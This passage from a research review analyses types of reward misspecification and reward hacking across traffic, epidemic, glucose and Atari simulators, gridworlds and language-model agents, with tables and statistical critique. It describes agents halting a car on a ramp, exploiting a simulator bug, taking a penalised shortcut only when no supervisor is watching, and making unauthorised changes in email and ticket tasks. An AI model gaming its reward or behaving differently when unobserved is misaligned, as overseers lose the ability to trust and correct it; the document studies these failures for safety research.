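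Larger networks reduced the risk further than smaller ones and used more insulin to do so. Since insulin also causes hypoglycaemia, they presumably timed the doses better, but the paper does not describe the timing. To compare costs, Pan and colleagues used average prices of $1,350 per emergency visit for a hypoglycaemic episode and $0.32 per unit of insulin. At these prices, the larger network's treatment cost more overall.

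They do not say how much more insulin it used or how many visits it prevented, but the prices imply a limit. If the larger network uses $\Delta U$ extra units and prevents $\Delta V$ visits, its treatment costs more when

$$0.32\,\Delta U>1350\,\Delta V,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\Delta U}{\Delta V}>\frac{1350}{0.32}\approx 4{,}219$$

The larger network must have used more than about 4,219 extra units of insulin for every visit it prevented. Giving a patient ten extra units a day costs $3.20 a day, which pays for itself if it prevents at least one visit every 422 days.

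Whether the agent counts as misaligned therefore depends on prices that have nothing to do with the agent. If insulin cost half as much, the limit would be about 8,438 units per visit, and the same treatment might be cheaper. It also depends on who pays. The cost measure counts only the bill for the episode, so a patient with good insurance could reasonably prefer what the larger network did.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a version that swaps the two roles, and the result was much worse. Agents trained on the proxy had a median true reward of −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the base policy and −43,400 for agents trained on the true reward. They show that a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each moment and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because the small differences add up. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the cost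 in this version as covering hospital visits as well as insulin. Hospital costs would not discourage dangerously high glucose, however, if only hypoglycaemic episodes lead to a bill, as Pan and colleagues' prices suggest. Withholding insulin would then save money on both insulin and hospital visits.

Together, these experiments show that neither health risk nor cost is a faulty measure in itself, but each is a poor proxy for the other. Cost is a much worse proxy for health risk than health risk is for cost.

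### The pacifist run in Riverraid

In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which they call a "pacifist run". The true reward was the game score. This mismatch looks worse than the one in the traffic environment, because the proxy penalises shooting, which is how a player ordinarily scores.

The mismatch was harmless by the study's test, because proxy and true reward rose together as the networks grew. Agents with more parameters steered better. They shot less often but survived much longer, and they scored points by passing checkpoints along the river. The proxy may still have lowered the score at every network size, since an agent trained on the score itself would probably have shot the enemies as well as passed the checkpoints.

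Riverraid differs from the other three cases in how an agent can improve its proxy reward. A plane that stays alive normally keeps flying and passes checkpoints. The rules of the game link survival to points, and the agent's actions cannot break that link. On the highway, high speeds mean short commutes only if cars don't stand still for minutes at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, but no rule of the simulator prevents it, and the agent controls the car that can do it. In the glucose and COVID environments, improving the proxy reward has a downside that the true reward includes and the proxy omits. Extra insulin costs money, and early restrictions reduce political support.

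A simulator bug also broke the connection between proxy and true reward in Riverraid. Some agents found a way to halt the plane at the beginning of a level while the simulation kept running. A stationary plane survives without firing, so these agents earned a high pacifist reward, but they can have passed few checkpoints, if any. Pan and colleagues do not report how many agents did this or how large their networks were. Their summary table still has a "No" for this proxy because true reward did not fall as the networks grew. For these agents, though, it failed in much the same way as the velocity proxy, since proxy reward was high while a vehicle stood still.

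## Scope errors

Even the right measure with the right weight makes a poor proxy if the designers apply it to only part of what matters. Let $D$ be the set of all the places, times or people that the designers care about, and let $m_x$ be the measure's value for one member $x$ of that set, such as the negative of the delay on one street. In a scope error, the proxy adds up the same values over a smaller set $S$:

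$$R=\sum_{x\in D}m_x\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde R=\sum_{x\in S}m_x,\qquad S\subset D$$

A scope error is also a misweighting in which everything outside the smaller set $S$ has a weight of zero. The set can be a place, a period or a group of people, as when a transport agency surveys only drivers.

The true return of a policy $\pi$ then splits into a measured part $M(\pi)$ and an unmeasured part $U(\pi)$:

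$$J(\pi,R)=M(\pi)+U(\pi)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,\tilde R)=M(\pi)$$

An agent trained on the proxy will increase $M$ whenever it can. The true reward falls when this reduces $U$ by more than it increases $M$.

### Displacement

Displacement occurs when an agent improves the measured part by moving harm outside it. This is possible only if the agent's actions affect what lies outside. If the agent can't affect $U$, then $U$ is the same for every policy, and the best policy for the proxy is also the best for the true reward, however small $S$ is. Actions that affect both parts can also improve both. For instance, clearing a crash off a highway quickly also shortens the queues on the streets that lead to it.

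A scope error causes harm only if there is a trade-off between outcomes inside and outside the reward's scope, which a shared resource can create. In a constructed example, side streets cross a highway at traffic lights, and the city monitors delay only on the highway. If the highway gets a share $h$ of the green time, the total delay is $45/h$ minutes on the highway and $25/(1-h)$ minutes on the side streets.

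| Highway's share of green time | Highway delay (min) | Side-street delay (min) | Change in proxy reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (at the start) | 90 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 75 | 62.5 | +15 | +2.5 |
| 75% | 60 | 100 | +30 | −20 |
| 90% | 50 | 250 | +40 | −160 |

Giving the highway 75 percent of the green time cuts its delay by 30 minutes but adds 50 minutes of delay on the side streets, so the proxy reward rises by 30 while the true reward falls by 20. A small trial at 60 percent would not have revealed the problem, because both rewards would have improved. Even with all of the green time, the highway would save at most 45 minutes, but the delay on the side streets can grow without limit.

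Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a general version of this problem. In their model, resources are limited and a principal cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the agent's reward covers only $J<L$ of them. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy indefinitely drives the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. The attributes need not be places or times, so the result covers more than scope errors. They also show that the principal can do better by updating the proxy over time, as a city might by adding monitors to side streets when residents complain.

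### The near-merge proxy

Pan and colleagues tested only one scope error. In the layout where cars merge from an on-ramp, the proxy monitors velocity only near the merge. True reward fell sharply as the networks grew, so they recorded both a misaligned outcome and a sharp transition. This shows that a scope error can do harm and that the harm can arrive suddenly, but a single case cannot show how often either happens.

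The case is also hard to interpret. Pan and colleagues describe what larger networks did under the proxy based on mean velocity over the whole road, but not under this one, so there is no direct evidence that the agents displaced delay beyond the monitored stretch. The proxy also seems to differ from the objective in both measure and scope. The summary table gives the objective as minimising commute and accelerations, while the proxy measures velocity, and only near the merge. Velocity over the whole road had already produced a misaligned outcome and a sharp transition in the same layout, so the wrong measure alone might explain the result. An experiment could isolate the effect of scope by measuring delay in both the true reward and the proxy, but restricting the proxy to the area near the merge.

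Restricting the monitored area could increase the reward for stopping a car on the ramp. In the earlier constructed example, holding the ramp car lowers its speed from 20 to 0 m/s and raises each highway car's from 27 to 30 m/s, so the mean velocity rises only if there are at least seven highway cars. But if the ramp car waits outside the monitored stretch, it drops out of the average, and the mean rises to 30 m/s even with a single highway car. When a proxy is an average over a restricted area, an agent can raise it by changing which cars are in the area. Pan and colleagues do not say where their monitored stretch begins, so this is only a possibility.

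Their detection benchmark provides weak evidence that the near-merge agents behaved differently from those trained on velocity over the whole road. The near-merge set contains 16 policies, nine of them problematic. The two detectors that use the mean difference from a trusted policy ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one in 47 of 63 pairs, while the detector that uses the range did so in only 36. For the whole-road velocity proxy, the range detector did better. The near-merge agents may therefore have driven differently throughout a run, not just at a few moments. But each set has its own trusted network, which could also explain the reversal.

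### Side effects and absent supervisors in gridworlds

Researchers were building rewards with restricted scope before Pan and colleagues named the type. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of tasks on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each task has a visible reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which captures what the designers want. In some tasks the two differ, and the visible reward then corresponds to a proxy and the performance function to the true reward.

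In the side-effects task, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal. A box blocks the direct route, and the agent pushes it by walking into it. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where the agent can't move it out again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can still push it back. The visible reward does not depend on where the box ends up, but the hidden function subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner and 5 if it is next to a continuous wall.

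Another task in the suite, the absent supervisor, is a purer scope error. A shortcut to the goal crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The hidden function always applies this penalty, but the visible reward applies it only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The two functions therefore differ only in the episodes where the penalty applies. The box task fits the type less clearly, since a penalty for a stuck box could equally count as a missing term.

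Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives scores for the routes in both tasks. The box task's short route earns 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones, while the detour earns 43 of each. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns 47 visible points and 17 hidden ones, compared with 41 of each for the long way round. The trade-offs have the same form as the one at the traffic lights:

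| Choice | Gain in proxy reward | Cost outside the proxy | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the highway 75% of green time | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Push the box into the corner | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Take the shortcut unsupervised | 6 | 30 | −24 |

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. In both tasks, the agents earned high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden function. They pushed the box regardless of whether the move was reversible, and they took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues expected this, because neither algorithm has a way to handle a reward that leaves something out.

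In the supervisor task, the agent takes the shortcut only because it can see when the penalty applies. If it could not tell whether a supervisor was present, the shortcut would earn 47 or 17 points with equal probability, an average of 32, which is less than the 41 points for the long way. Hidden inspections in just over a fifth of episodes would be enough to make the long way better, since $47-30p<41$ when $p>0.2$. Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections for this reason, citing the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates always feel watched. A city that cannot afford to monitor every street could similarly monitor a random selection and change it often.

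*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) extends the side-effects task, reusing the box and treating side effects as damage to tasks that the agent may have to do later. On this view, the scope error is that the reward stops when the agent reaches the goal, although the position of the box still matters afterwards. Even the preferred route is not fully reversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it.

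*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses a larger grid of living cells that change even when the agent does nothing. The main reward ignores the green cells, and a separate score compares their final arrangement with the one that would have arisen without the agent. This comparison keeps changes that would have happened anyway from counting against the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about four points to the score.

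### Language models in the same tasks

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the gridworlds into text. At each step, the prompt shows a language model the grid as characters, identifies the model's own symbol and includes the last four steps, but does not mention goals, rewards or safety. The model then chooses one of four moves. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models over 100 episodes per task and limited each episode to 50 steps instead of the original 100. They use Leike and colleagues' term "specification problems" for all tasks in which the visible and hidden functions differ, and do not use the word "scope".

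| Model | Box task, visible | Box task, hidden | Supervisor task, visible | Supervisor task, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 22.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 25.8 | 12.3 |

In the box task, the gap between visible and hidden reward is the average hidden penalty, which cannot exceed ten points per episode. GPT-5-mini's gap of 6.4 therefore means it left the box in an irreversible position in at least 64 percent of episodes. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the figure is at least 95 percent. Çağatan and Zhao nevertheless do not regard the gap as large.

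However, these results are weak evidence about proxies because the models did not know what the reward was. In the supervisor task, they took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. The long way would have earned about 41 visible points every time, more than any model averaged, so the models were maximising neither the proxy nor the true reward.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward, including the supervisor task but not the box task. They used GRPO, which samples several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score better than the rest. Before training, models of every size scored around −50 or lower on both visible and hidden reward. After training, hidden reward was near zero for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Two of the three runs at 7 billion parameters reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden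 points. The runs at 14 billion reached about 40 and 25, although they ended before training had fully converged.

The 14-billion-parameter model seems to have learned to tell supervised episodes from unsupervised ones. By Gallego's scores, a model that always takes the shortcut would average 32 visible points, and one that takes it only when unsupervised would average 44. A visible reward of 40 requires taking the long way in most supervised episodes. Yet the hidden reward rose with model size, so the outcome would not count as misaligned under Pan and colleagues' test, which requires a drop. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap between visible and hidden reward was about 15 points, which is what a model would lose on average by taking the shortcut in every unsupervised episode.

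Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, saying that the models settle on the shortcut before they discover the safe route. They tried finer credit for individual steps, prompts that encourage exploration, a longer history and a bonus for varied outputs, but none of these solved the problem. Better exploration seems unlikely to solve it in this task, because the shortcut earns six more visible points than the safe route when the supervisor is absent, so an agent that had tried both would still choose the shortcut.

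Information from outside the reward can help correct scope errors. Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash plan routes for the box task over three rounds, rewriting their own instructions after each round. Models that saw only the visible reward ended with a median of 45 visible and 35 hidden points. Models that also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step ended with 43 of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the hidden function with a fixed prompt (38 points) than after reflecting on visible reward alone, though this comparison used only three runs per condition. The warnings come from the hidden function, so the method needs someone who can recognise harm that the reward omits, even if they cannot state a rule against it.

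Agents that work in ordinary software also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change. A reward for task success alone would give these runs full marks. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found that the automated checks in two agent benchmarks pass some runs with unrequested changes.

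## Sharp transitions and gradual decline compared by type

A developer who tests each new, more capable agent can notice a gradual decline in true reward and stop there, but will see no sign of a sudden collapse until it happens. Pan and colleagues found sharp transitions and argue that extrapolating past trends is therefore not enough to ensure safety. It would help to know whether the type of misspecification predicts whether the decline will be gradual or sharp.

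### The nine outcomes

| Type | Environment | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Misaligned outcome | Sharp transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Traffic | Underpenalises acceleration | No | No |
| Misweighting | Traffic | Underpenalises lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Misweighting | COVID | Underpenalises health cost | No | No |
| Misweighting | Riverraid | Downweights smooth movement | No | No |
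| Ontological mismatch | Traffic | Velocity in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Ontological mismatch | COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Ontological mismatch | Riverraid | Survival with little shooting in place of score | No | No |
| Ontological mismatch | Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |
| Scope error | Traffic | Velocity near the merge only | Yes | Yes |

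One of the four misweightings had a misaligned outcome, with a sharp transition. Three of the four ontological mismatches had misaligned outcomes, two with sharp transitions. The only scope error also had a misaligned outcome with a sharp transition. Overall, four of the five misaligned outcomes involved sharp transitions, and glucose was the exception.

### How much nine cases can show

On these counts, misweighting looks like the mildest type of error. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, measures how easily chance could produce such a difference. With the nine verdicts fixed, there are 126 ways to assign the label "misweighting" to four of the proxies at random. In 26 of them, the number of misaligned misweightings is at least as improbable as the observed number, so $p=26/126$, or about 0.21. For sharp transitions, which occurred with one of the four misweightings and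 three of the other five proxies, $p=66/126$, or about 0.52.

With five of the nine proxies misaligned, the test could have shown misweighting to be milder at the conventional p-value threshold of 0.05 only if no misweighted proxy had been misaligned and every other proxy had been. Longer training on what appears to be the misweighted Riverraid proxy lowered the true reward, and changing the verdict on that one proxy to misaligned raises the first p-value from 0.21 to 0.52. The test also takes the verdicts on sharpness as given, although Pan and colleagues marked the transitions on plots without reporting a statistical test.

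Only the five misaligned outcomes involve a decline. The decline was sharp for the misweighting, the scope error and two of the three ontological mismatches, and gradual for the third mismatch. With only one gradual decline, there is almost no variation for the type of misspecification to explain.

Type is also confounded with environment. The only scope error is in traffic, and the only glucose proxy is an ontological mismatch. Three of the four traffic proxies produced sharp transitions, compared with one of the five proxies elsewhere. Fisher's test gives $p\approx 0.21$, so environment separates the sharp cases better than type does. However, choosing the traffic group after seeing the results makes the difference look stronger than it is.

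Comparing proxies within the same environment avoids the problem but leaves very little data. In traffic, one of the four proxies showed no misalignment, and it was one of the two misweightings. In COVID, one of the two proxies showed none, and it was again the misweighting. If type made no difference, each result would occur half the time and both a quarter of the time. Riverraid had no misaligned outcomes and glucose had only one proxy, so neither adds evidence.

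The training algorithm is another possible explanation. All four sharp transitions came from agents that Pan and colleagues trained with PPO, while the gradual decline in the glucose environment came from agents trained with SAC.

### Finer control and better information

Pan and colleagues found that the true reward declined more smoothly when they varied something other than network size. In the traffic experiment, they kept network size fixed and let the agent control its acceleration more finely. The proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. They do not say which of the four traffic proxies they used. More random testing in the COVID experiment had a similar effect, but the true reward fell only slightly. They do not describe either decline as a phase transition.

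Leaving political cost out of the COVID reward led to a sudden loss as the network grew but only a slight one as higher testing rates improved the agent's information. This may be because network size varied by a factor of at least 100, and a narrower range of testing rates might not reach the point where behaviour changes. In any case, a finding of a sharp transition applies to a particular combination of proxy, environment and way of making the agent more capable.

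### Correlation as a rival predictor

Pan and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between proxy and true reward from 30 runs of each policy. Most of the correlations were positive, and only the merging layout with the velocity proxy had a negative one. A proxy of any type might be expected to fail if it barely correlates with the true reward.

That pair of rewards also showed the most reward hacking, while a positively correlated pair showed some and a highly correlated pair none. This order is consistent with correlation predicting harm, but three pairs would fall into it by chance one time in six. Each correlation is also uncertain because it is based on only thirty runs. With that many runs, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73.

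Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy in terms of correlation, and they found a positive correlation for average speed in the merging layout, where Pan and colleagues had found a negative one. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs by an agent in training, while Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of driving by a policy that imitates people. If the agent stops on the ramp in some runs and merges in others, the runs with the highest mean speed may also have the longest commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely, so moments of fast traffic go with short commutes. The correlation therefore depends on whose driving is measured, and a designer who measures it on human driving won't learn that an agent may stop on the ramp.

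Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much protection a correlation offers. Let $r$ be the correlation under the base policy. Let $G$ be the agent's improvement over the base policy in true reward and $\tilde G$ its improvement in proxy reward, each counted in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G\ge\frac{\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the states and actions the agent visits differ from those the base policy visits. It is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the base policy, and 999 if the agent spends all its time in situations that make up a thousandth of the base policy's experience.

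At a correlation of 0.9, an agent with $\chi^2=999$ would have to beat the base policy's proxy reward by 13.8 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement in true reward. At a correlation of 0.5, it would need 27.4. If the situations the agent seeks out made up a hundredth of the base policy's experience instead of a thousandth, 4.3 standard deviations would be enough at a correlation of 0.9. The agent's distance from the base policy can therefore matter more than the initial correlation. If the agent reaches situations that the base policy never meets, the formula guarantees no improvement.

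Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a given proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The resulting policy had the best expected worst-case return of the methods compared. The method also produces feature weights for the worst case, which show where the policy is most vulnerable and how a designer might revise the proxy. A variant of Laidlaw and colleagues' method earned more average reward than the original at correlations of about 0.9 and 0.7 in the traffic environment, and at nearly all tested correlations in the COVID environment.

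### One type, two shapes of decline

Laidlaw and colleagues' results on the three shared simulators show how much the damage can vary within a single type. Their traffic and COVID proxies correspond to Pan and colleagues' ontological mismatches, and their glucose mismatch is the same kind with the proxy and true reward swapped. The last column below is the loss from training on the proxy divided by the gain from training on the true reward, both measured from the base policy.

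| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Loss relative to possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | 41 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | 18 |

On this measure, the traffic mismatch did more than 20 times as much damage as the COVID mismatch. All three proxies correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, and all three led to reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues chose known examples of reward hacking and tuned the training to produce it, so these results do not show that most positively correlated proxies fail.

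They also provide a separate check on which declines are sharp. To prevent reward hacking, they subtract a penalty from the proxy reward when the agent departs from the base policy. Weakening this penalty gives the agent a larger effective range of policies, much as a bigger network might. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for a version of the penalty that is based on the states and actions the agent visits. The penalty weakens by a factor of 2 or 2.5 from each row to the next.

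| Penalty strength, traffic | True reward, traffic | Penalty strength, glucose | True reward, glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | −1,510 | 0.015 | −48,900 |
| 0.0001 | −1,250 | 0.006 | −61,900 |
| 0.00005 | −53,390 | 0.003 | −101,200 |
| 0.000025 | −56,860 | 0.0015 | −181,600 |
| 0.00001 | −58,850 | 0.0006 | −364,300 |
| 0.000005 | −61,240 | 0.0003 | −497,900 |

In traffic, nearly all of the loss occurs when the penalty strength is halved from 0.0001 to 0.00005. At the lower strength, the standard deviation between runs is 23,770, which would fit one of the five runs not blocking the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues report 60 medians for traffic, covering all versions and strengths of the penalty, and none lies between −42,240 and −2,460, so the agents seem either to block the ramp or not, with hardly anything in between.

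In glucose, each weakening of the penalty makes the outcome somewhat worse, except with the version that uses the $\chi^2$ measure to compare only the agent's choice of action in each situation. With that version, a single halving of the penalty lowered the median from −94,200 to −580,700. The COVID results are harder to interpret. With the version shown in the table, one halving lowered the median from −11.9 to −29.4, but the standard deviation after the halving was 25.

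These results mostly agree with Pan and colleagues, who found a sharp transition for the traffic mismatch and a gradual decline for the glucose one. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their glucose agents with PPO, so SAC probably doesn't fully explain the gradual decline in that environment. The comparison is imperfect because the roles of the glucose rewards are reversed and weakening a penalty is not the same as enlarging a network. Still, in both studies the two ontological mismatches produced differently shaped declines, which suggests that the environment explains the shape better than the type of misspecification does.

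### Why a fixed proxy can turn harmful

An agent trained on a fixed proxy can gain true reward for a long time and then start losing it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Its return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that never act at random. The proxy and the true reward each define a direction through this shape, along which the return under that reward rises fastest.

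Karwowski and colleagues assume that training roughly follows steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. From the middle of the shape, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it slides along the face. This still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

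The constructed example from the discussion of misweighting shows this in two dimensions. Policies A, B and C score (10, 0), (8, 6) and (2, 9) on two features. The true weights are (1, 1) and the proxy weights are (1, 0.25). Suppose the agent can also mix policies at random, doing nothing scores (0, 0), and training starts from (2, 2). For simplicity, training follows steepest ascent in the plane of the two scores.

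| Stage of training | Feature scores | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2) | 2.5 | 4 |
| Path reaches the edge between A and B | (8.77, 3.69) | 9.69 | 12.46 |
| Path ends at A | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |

The first stretch brings 96 percent of the total gain in proxy reward and more than triples the true reward. Over the last 4 percent of the gain, the true reward falls by 2.46 points. Whether this loss looks sudden depends partly on the horizontal axis. After its peak, the true reward declines steadily when plotted against distance travelled, but it falls steeply when plotted against proxy reward, losing eight points for every point of proxy reward gained.

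In this example, the only warning comes from the proxy reward, whose gain per unit of distance falls from 1.03 to 0.08 while the true reward keeps rising right up to the edge. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this gain never increases along a path of steepest ascent, and they derive a stopping rule from this result. Under the rule, a designer who can put an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward stops training once the gain is so small that some true reward within that angle could start falling. The angle in the example is 31 degrees, and the rule would stop the agent at the edge with a true reward of 12.46. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

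This picture fits the checks on action resolution and observation quality well. In both, the proxy reward hardly changed while the true reward fell, as it would when moving along a face almost perpendicular to the proxy's direction. It fits the sharp transitions less well, because Pan and colleagues describe those as thresholds where the proxy reward rises rapidly, whereas under steepest ascent the proxy reward is already rising more slowly by the time the true reward starts to fall.

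A rapid rise in proxy reward suggests that the larger networks found a strategy that smaller ones could not reach by gradual improvement. On the merging road, a car that creeps onto the highway probably slows traffic more than one that merges briskly or one that never merges. An agent that moved gradually from merging to stopping would lose proxy reward on the way, so it would tend to settle on one or the other. In the glucose task, each small increase in insulin slightly lowers risk and slightly raises cost, so a gradual decline is less surprising. The COVID task does not fit this explanation neatly. A government can also bring restrictions forward one day at a time, yet Pan and colleagues recorded a sharp transition.

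The geometry depends only on the direction of the proxy, the direction of the true reward and the shape of the set of policies, so a misweighting and an ontological mismatch that pointed in the same direction in the same environment would do the same harm. The true reward can fall at a face only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to that face. In the example, the first angle is 31 degrees and the second is 4.4 degrees.

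Karwowski and colleagues also tested how often such drops happen. They generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, drew two random reward functions for each, and blended them to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. They varied optimisation strength by changing how strongly they pushed the agent towards random actions. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 results, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Pan and colleagues recorded a fall for five of their nine proxies, or 56 percent. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies by hand to study misspecification, and the 19.3 percent includes drops of any size.

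Karwowski and colleagues measured a drop as the gap between the highest true reward at any strength of optimisation and the true reward at full strength, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. This measures an agent's loss consistently, but it gives a sudden fall and a slow one of the same size the same score. Larger angles between proxy and true reward went with larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.29, so the angle accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of states made no detectable difference. Drops also varied between kinds of environment, although the researchers warn that other differences between those environments could be responsible.

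### Detection by type

The types differ more clearly in Pan and colleagues' benchmark for detecting problematic policies than in the outcomes, though each set has only 10 to 23 policies. The detector based on the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two policies' action probabilities differ, had an AUROC of 81.0 and 88.9 percent on the two misweighting sets, 74.6 percent on the scope-error set, and only 52.7 and 45.2 percent on the two ontological sets. The range detector, which uses a related measure, the Hellinger distance, did better on the ontological sets but worse on the other three. All three types appear on the merging road, so the simulator alone does not explain the differences, but differences between the trusted policies might.

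## Where the types overlap and which errors they leave out

The comparison of outcomes by type uses Pan and colleagues' labels unchanged. But four of their nine proxies could reasonably be labeled differently, and some errors that other researchers have studied fit none of the three types well.

### Boundary cases

The COVID proxy leaves out the true reward's political term. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological mismatch, but that type requires two measures of the same concept, and the proxy has no measure of political cost. The label fits only if the concept is as broad as the overall cost of an epidemic. Misweighting, with a weight of zero, seems closer, although their definition requires both rewards to capture the same goals. Taken literally, the definitions put a proxy with a thousandth of the proper political weight and a proxy with none in different types, even though agents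 trained on the two would behave almost identically.

The glucose proxy has a similar problem. If its risk measure were exactly proportional to the expected number of hospital visits, the proxy would be the true reward, treatment cost, with the price of insulin set to zero.

According to the summary table, the Riverraid proxy includes a shooting penalty that is not in the game score, and none of the three definitions mentions added terms. The near-merge traffic proxy both replaces commute time with velocity and measures velocity in only one place, so it is a pure scope error only when compared with velocity over the whole road.

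| Proxy | Label in the study | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores political cost | Ontological mismatch | Zero weight on political cost |
| Health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological mismatch | Roughly, zero weight on insulin cost |
| Survival with little shooting in place of score | Ontological mismatch | Added penalty for shooting |
| Velocity near the merge only | Scope error | Wrong measure over too small an area |

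How the proxies are classified affects the comparison between types. Under the original labels, one of the four misweightings and four of the five other proxies had misaligned outcomes. If the COVID and glucose proxies in the table count as misweightings, three of six misweightings and two of three other proxies had misaligned outcomes, and misweighting no longer looks much milder than the other types.

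### How every error can become a misweighting

A more general argument turns all three types into misweighting:

1. Every term in either reward is a measurable quantity, such as mean commute time or mean velocity near the merge.
2. A researcher can put all of these quantities on one list, with each measure over each region as a separate feature.
3. Each reward is then a weighted sum over the whole list, with a weight of zero for any feature it does not use.
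4. Two rewards that combine the same features with different weights differ by a misweighting.
5. Every difference between the two rewards is therefore a misweighting.

With invented weights, the traffic rewards would look like this:

| Feature | True reward | Underpenalises acceleration | Velocity replaces commute | Velocity near merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean commute time | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
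| Mean velocity, whole road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean velocity near the merge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Acceleration | −1 | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |

In a finite environment, any two reward functions can be written as different weights on the same list of features. A policy's return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, so each state-action pair can serve as a feature, with its reward as the weight.

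A very short list has the opposite effect. If its only item is "quality of traffic flow", then commute time plus acceleration is one measure of that item and commute time plus a tenth of acceleration is another, so even a simple misweighting counts as an ontological mismatch.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Pan and colleagues define misweighting in terms of what the designers want, and nobody wants high velocity near the merge for its own sake. The true reward can include that feature with a weight of zero, but this doesn't make it one of the designers' goals. This objection works only if there is an independent way to decide what the goals are and how finely to divide them. Designers may disagree about whether health, economic and political costs are three goals or parts of one. The type of an error therefore depends on a list of features as well as the two reward functions. To test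 whether type predicts harm, a researcher would have to fix that list before seeing the results.

### Repair with and without types

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair rewards without asking which type of error they contain. They write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction:

$$R(s,a,s')=\tilde R(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The correction $g$ contains the missing weight on each feature for a misweighting, the difference between the two measures for an ontological mismatch, and everything outside the monitored area for a scope error. Any proxy has such a correction, and the Preference-Based Reward Repair method trains a neural network to estimate it.

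In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward, then uses preferences between the agent's runs and those of a reference policy to find where the reward is wrong. Two extra terms in the training loss constrain the correction. The first keeps it small for pairs of runs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, the second favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one.

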